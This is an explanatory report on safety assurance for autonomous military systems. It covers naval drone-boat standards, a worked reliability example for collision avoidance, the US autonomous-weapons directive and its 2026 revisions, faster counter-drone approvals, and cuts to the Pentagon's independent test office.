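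Aviation also lacks a finished standard, though drafting is further along. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write technical standards for aircraft, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in late 2025. Both documents mainly cover AI that assists or works alongside people, and EASA does not regulate military aircraft.

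The European Defence Agency's safety group for crewless vessels, SARUMS, has produced a six-point scale of autonomy. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, point out that it classifies a ship as a whole, which suits small boats better than a warship whose engines, radar and weapons may each have a different degree of autonomy. The scale does not specify how safe a vessel must be.

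| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| JSP 936, part 1 | In force since 2024; review due by November 2026 |
| Def Stan 00-056, safety management | In force; does not address AI |
| Def Stan 00-055, software safety | In force; covers machine learning only |
| International Naval Boat Code | In use; sets goals and lets owners choose how to meet them |
| IEC 61508, safety of electronic systems | In force; written mainly for predictable systems |
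| IEC TR 5469, AI in safety functions | Published in 2024 as advice |
| IEC safety framework for defence | In draft in mid-2025; will not address AI directly |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary version scheduled for 2026; no mandatory code in force |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard for machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324) | In draft in 2025 |
| EASA rules on machine learning | Guidance published; formal specifications proposed in 2025 |
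| SARUMS scale of autonomy | Published guidance; not a safety requirement |
| NATO certification standard for responsible AI | In development in 2024 |

Baker and Balfour found no agreed minimum for how far away a crewless naval boat must detect an obstacle or how quickly it must stop. An engineer designing one would probably want these figures first.

### A collision-avoidance system, worked through

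Barker and colleagues use a hypothetical collision-avoidance system for a boat to show how much the existing standards can cover. A neural network identifies objects in the boat's camera images, and other software plans a safe route around them. Radar provides a second source of data, and the network does not learn while at sea. The hazard is that the system misses another vessel and steers into it.

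Under IEC 61508, engineers assess the risk and assign the system a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function in constant use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Barker and colleagues do not assign a level to their example, so the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a duty holder will accept one collision from this cause per million hours. Suppose also that the boat meets another vessel on a collision course every 10 hours, and that in nine cases out of ten the other crew would avoid a collision even if the boat did nothing. The system may then miss no more than one such vessel in 10,000. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating that directly requires 30,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter every 10 hours, a single boat would need to run continuously for about 34 years.

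Adding radar to cameras can greatly reduce the number of vessels a system misses. If the cameras miss one vessel in 100, and the radar misses one in 100 of those, the system misses one in 10,000. This assumes that the radar detects the vessels the cameras miss as reliably as it detects others, but a low fibreglass boat in heavy rain may be hard for both to detect.

| Of the vessels the cameras miss, the radar also misses | Missed by both | Resulting collision rate |
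|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per million hours |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 per 20,000 hours |

To confirm the first row, testers would need about 300 vessels that the cameras had missed and the radar had caught. If the cameras miss only one in 100, finding 300 such cases takes about 30,000 encounters, so the second sensor has not reduced the amount of ordinary testing. Testers could save time by staging difficult cases, with small boats in bad weather, but the result would depend on whether those cases resembled the ones the boat would meet in service.

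The available evidence mostly concerns how engineers built the system. The IEC's advice sorts AI into three classes. Conventional methods can fully assure Class 1, but Class 2 needs additional ones. No accepted method can assure Class 3, which includes software that keeps learning in the open sea. Barker and colleagues put their example in Class 2. They would check, among other things, that the training images cover enough types of vessel, weather and sea, that independent people labelled them, and that reviewers checked a sample of the labels for mistakes.

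These checks are sensible, and poor labels could cause a collision. But the published example does not specify how many pictures or labellers are enough, and even very careful labelling does not directly establish a miss rate of one in 10,000. Barker and colleagues propose their method as evidence for only part of a safety case.

### Do standards have to come first?

A binding international code is not expected until about 2032, and it would not apply to navies. The Naval Authority uses a goal-based approach, which requires a boat to avoid collisions, for example, and leaves the owner to argue in a safety case that it will. A prescriptive rule might instead require the boat to detect a kayak at 300 metres. Bain argues that the flexibility of the goal-based approach lets the Authority certify novel boats in stages. The Authority has issued more than 50 certificates, which shows that the approach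 is practical but not that the boats are safe.

There are good reasons not to set figures too early. Rules for crewed ships grew out of thousands of accidents, as Baker and Balfour point out, and crewless boats have no such history. A figure that suits a workboat will not suit a 300-metre container ship. A poorly chosen figure might also lead builders to meet the test without making the boat safer.

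But when a goal has no benchmark, the outcome can depend on the assessor, as NavyX found. An unwritten standard may also be easier to lower when leaders want a system quickly. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), a commentary that calls for mandatory testing. Spayne and colleagues go furthest, since they would delay widespread purchases until new assurance methods are ready.

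Most of the engineers take a position in between. Baker and Balfour want minimum benchmarks for each size and purpose of vessel, with room for judgement, and Barker and colleagues want standard evidence inside a safety case. This is the most persuasive position, because some benchmarks do not need a long accident record. A boat at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second. If it takes three seconds to recognise an obstacle and 60 metres to stop, it has to detect the obstacle from at least 106 metres away. The Naval Authority could require that now, and 300 staged approaches without a missed detection would show that the boat fails less than once in 100. It will take longer to judge how well a boat handles a crowded strait.

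Until then, both the Naval Authority and Barker and colleagues would expand autonomy gradually, with people ready to step in. Frizell and Weir suggest this safeguard may not work, because automation tends to fail suddenly and in the hardest situations, when the person on standby has not been following events and may be out of practice. They advise designers to avoid, where possible, putting the machine in control and relying on a person to take over at short notice.

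How much this matters depends on how long the operator has to take control. If two boats approach each other at a combined 50 knots, a clear zone of 3 nautical miles gives the operator about three and a half minutes. In a harbour, with the other boat 100 metres away, the operator would have about four seconds.

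## United States rules on autonomous weapons and testing

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Unlike Britain's JSP 936, it covers only weapons, and it applies whether or not they use AI. Its purpose is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack.

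### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself towards one tank chosen by a soldier is semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a drone that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

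Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, as some jammers do, are also exempt. The directive does not apply at all to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools, mines or systems that are not weapons.

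The table applies these definitions to systems like those described earlier.

| System | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Unarmed drone boat on a towline | Outside the directive |
| Software that ranks targets for planners, such as Maven | Outside, unless it counts as part of a weapon system |
| Drone that steers itself to a vehicle an operator has picked | Covered, but needs no senior approval |
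| Patriot defending a base in automatic mode | Covered, but needs no senior approval |
| Drone boat that searches for enemy ships and attacks them | Needs senior approval twice |

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense when missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, but it also covers Patriot, despite the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements and get the usual procurement approvals, and officials must record why the exemption applies.

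In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike increasingly happens in that software rather than in the drone. This change would bring future command software under review, but it might have made little difference at Minab, where people reportedly made the final decision.

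### Two reviews and a waiver

Three senior officials must approve a non-exempt weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

The first review covers the design and plans. Reviewers check, for example, that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also check that the way it chooses targets accounts for the risk to bystanders. In the second review, they look for results from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Operators must have adequate training, and somebody must be monitoring for changes that could cause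 failures. Engineers must also have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

For a drone boat that hunts ships, the first review might approve a design that confines the boat to a ten-kilometre square for two hours. The second would require evidence that the boat stays inside that square even when an enemy jams its satellite navigation.

A weapon must pass both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the reviewers approved. The directive does not specify how much retraining of a neural network counts as such a change, so developers and reviewers could reasonably disagree.

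In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive both reviews. The directive does not define urgency or give the waiver an expiry date. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon exempted from the reviews would still have to be tested.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the waiver as a loophole. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. That could mean the military was not building such weapons, or that the exemptions covered those it was building.

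### Testing without a pass mark

All weapons under the directive must be tested realistically against an adversary who adapts, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. After any later software change, they must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

Testers must also identify any new operating states. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require them to test the whole system again. This requirement is useful because unwanted changes of state contributed to Watchkeeper's landing crashes and to the drone boat accident under tow. Neither vehicle was armed, so the directive would not have covered either of them, even if Watchkeeper had been American.

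To prevent mode confusion, the directive also requires controls to show the weapon's status clearly, including which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take itself.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive leaves the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If the acceptable level were one unintended attack in 1,000, the 3/n rule would require about 3,000 realistic test attacks without an error. Few programmes could afford that many live-weapon tests, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

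### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch objects that the key terms are ambiguous. The requirement does not mean that a person must approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the revision did not add a human-in-the-loop requirement.

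Commanders can instead exercise judgement when they plan an attack. For example, a commander might send a drone boat for one hour into waters where reconnaissance has found only enemy warships. Near a ferry route, appropriate judgement might require live video and a way to call the boat back. This flexibility lets one rule cover very different weapons, but the phrase alone is not enough to determine whether a particular weapon complies.

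Pentagon officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, though it may be current practice.

A Senate committee tried to define the phrase more precisely in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, have a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Taken literally, this would rule out both a common way of dealing with jamming and any drone with no radio link, such as the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

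### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) was therefore 3 September. Three months after that date, no updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it.

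The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. It separately gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. Those methods could matter more than the update if they include the numerical thresholds that the directive lacks.

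Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire. In a letter, he warned that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident, which might lead a host country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace (Gallego, 2026).

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The Patriot accidents suggest that wanting reliable weapons may not be enough, since the Army presumably wanted the Patriot to be reliable.

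### AI that acts while a person watches

In April 2026, the Pentagon also approved an unannounced revision of the military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how commanders decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document and described it in an article republished by NDTV. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

The doctrine says that a person initiates actions at present, but a new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. This forecast does not authorise any particular weapon, and any such weapon would still have to go through the Directive 3000.09 process. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

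The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. These warnings are sensible, but the arrangement the doctrine foresees would make them harder to follow. Suppose software proposes 60 attacks an hour and a person has time to check 20. The other 40 wait if each attack needs approval, but go ahead unchecked if the person only monitors. If one proposal in 100 is mistaken, an unchecked mistake would get through about every two and a half hours under monitoring.

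AI could reduce errors if it did the checking instead, as some former officials suggested after the Minab strike. The doctrine proposes using AI to corroborate target data from several sources.

### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of equipment that detects, jams or shoots down drones. Many of these systems defend bases under an operator's supervision, so they probably do not need senior review under Directive 3000.09. The memo speeds up the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which are among the main checks that remain for these systems.

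Officials must now count delay as an operational risk alongside the risk of using the equipment. ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information.

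A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance in November told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The correction also changed which lawyers coordinate the reviews.

The services may no longer repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids waste when two services buy an identical jammer for similar bases. But deciding what counts as the same use is difficult. A jammer that is safe at a remote desert base might interfere with airliners if troops install it near an airport. An official who asks for a new review there may have to defend the delay.

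The memo also tells officials to give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. These approvals resemble the staged certificates that Britain's Naval Authority gives to drone boats. They can be a good way to gather evidence, but they work only if somebody collects that evidence and withdraws the approval when the results are bad.

The official announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members. But the incentives favour approval, because a refusal requires a signed explanation and the published accounts mention no similar requirement for an approval.

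### Cuts to the independent test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a Pentagon office, separate from the services that buy weapons, that tests whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for such tests of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes, and judges whether the results give enough confidence in the weapons.

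In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* counts one senior executive separately, for a new total of 46, and reports that the order also removed most of the 100 to 200 contractors. CBS News puts the earlier number of civilians at 118. By all these counts, the office lost at least half its staff.

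According to the memo, the savings would be over $300 million a year, about four-fifths of the office's $377 million cost as reported by CBS News. MeriTalk's *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes Hegseth as saying the reason was that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The office was to keep its core legal duties.

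The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing*. The test office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. Based on DefenseScoop's figures, the number of programmes per employee rose from about two to almost four, even before counting the lost contractors. Staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

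These views come from people whose office had just been cut, and they describe a risk, not a known accident. Still, these people are well placed to know which tests they no longer have time to examine. In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Meanwhile, the Senate committee's draft bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries.

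The Pentagon is also short of people to advise on AI. By February, the division that helps teach its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article also describes a GAO survey, published in October, of officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the more than 300 under way. But an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval cannot properly enter service without a monitoring plan, so officials should make one early.

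### Who checks code written by AI?

Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to treat AI-written code as "unverified input", according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for safety or security. The developers remain accountable for the code and must record which AI models they used. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that AI-written code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand.

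The rule stops a team from skipping a test on the grounds that a capable AI wrote the code, but it does not guarantee a careful review. If AI triples the amount of code and the number of reviewers stays the same, they can give each line only a third of the attention, and they may start trusting the code because it is usually right. Reviewing code also does little to catch a mistaken specification like Watchkeeper's.

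### A command that might buy and test its own drones

The Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 to speed up the military's use of drones. It wants Congress to let the command buy equipment and act in some ways like a separate armed service. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that congressional support is uncertain.

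Under Directive 3000.09 (2023), each service develops its own autonomous weapons, tests them and submits them for senior review. If the new command took over these jobs, it would be responsible both for fielding drones quickly and for producing much of the evidence that they were safe. The services already have this conflict of interest, which is one reason for an independent test office. The command's weapons would still need approval from the same senior officials under the directive.

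### The case for speed and the case for testing

Supporters of faster approval argue that waiting can also kill people. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. A spokesperson for the task force described the approach as "treating administrative delay as risk" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). Bondar and Mande add that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia learns from every use of its autonomous weapons.

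The first argument depends heavily on the threat. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a counter-drone system would save one life a month at a base under regular attack, and a full safety review takes six months. Six people would die during the wait. If the review has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people, it saves two lives on average, so the base should not wait. At a base in the United States where the system would save one life every ten years, a six-month wait would lead to 0.05 deaths on average, so the same review is clearly worthwhile. A rule that allows the system to be used before the review is finished may therefore suit a war zone but be too permissive in the United States. The September memo covers bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States.

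The argument about learning supports experiments more than a weaker approval process. Bondar and Mande want the military to experiment in its own training areas and to study systematically how autonomous systems fail. This work requires testers, so it is hard to reconcile with cutting their numbers.

Defenders of independent testing also argue that it protects soldiers' lives. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that cuts to the Pentagon's testing office will send troops into combat with poorly tested equipment, and that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how it could be efficient to gut an office that makes sure equipment is safe, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Critics fear losing an "honest broker",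 because a military service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to want it to pass its tests.

Patriot's history supports part of this case. Testing saves lives only if somebody has the authority and the will to act on the results, and nobody fixed Patriot's misidentification fault even though operational tests had revealed it before the war.

### What evidence would settle the question?

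To tell whether faster approval has reduced safety, investigators would need to compare accidents per flight hour, or per engagement, for similar systems before and after the change. They would also need to count peacetime and wartime accidents separately. The total number of accidents is not enough, because it could rise as the military uses many more drones.

Serious accidents may be too rare to show quickly whether faster approval has raised the accident rate. If the rate doubled from one to two per 10,000 hours, one would expect about five accidents in the 50,000 hours before the change and ten in the 50,000 hours after it. But even if the rate had not changed, at least ten of 15 accidents would fall in the second period by chance about 15% of the time. With 200,000 hours in each period, the expected numbers would be 20 and 40, and an increase that large would occur by chance less than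 1% of the time.

Near misses would give an earlier warning because they are more common. If there were ten for every accident, 50,000 hours in each period would produce about 50 near misses in the first and 100 in the second. But the comparison would work only if people reported them equally well in both periods, and a unit under pressure to move fast might report fewer.

A more direct test would be to give a full independent review to 20 randomly chosen systems with interim approval. If the reviews found no serious faults that the faster process had missed, the 3/n rule would suggest that fewer than about one in seven systems with interim approval had such a fault. Finding several such faults would be strong evidence that the faster process was missing too much, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

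Supporters of faster approval also need evidence. They could count attacks on bases that were waiting for approved equipment and estimate how many the equipment would have stopped. The counter-drone memo will help because it now requires officials to report delays and denials. The task force will also keep shared hazard assessments, but these are predictions, not records of what went wrong after approval.

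The Senate committee's draft bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the missing half of the comparison. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported.
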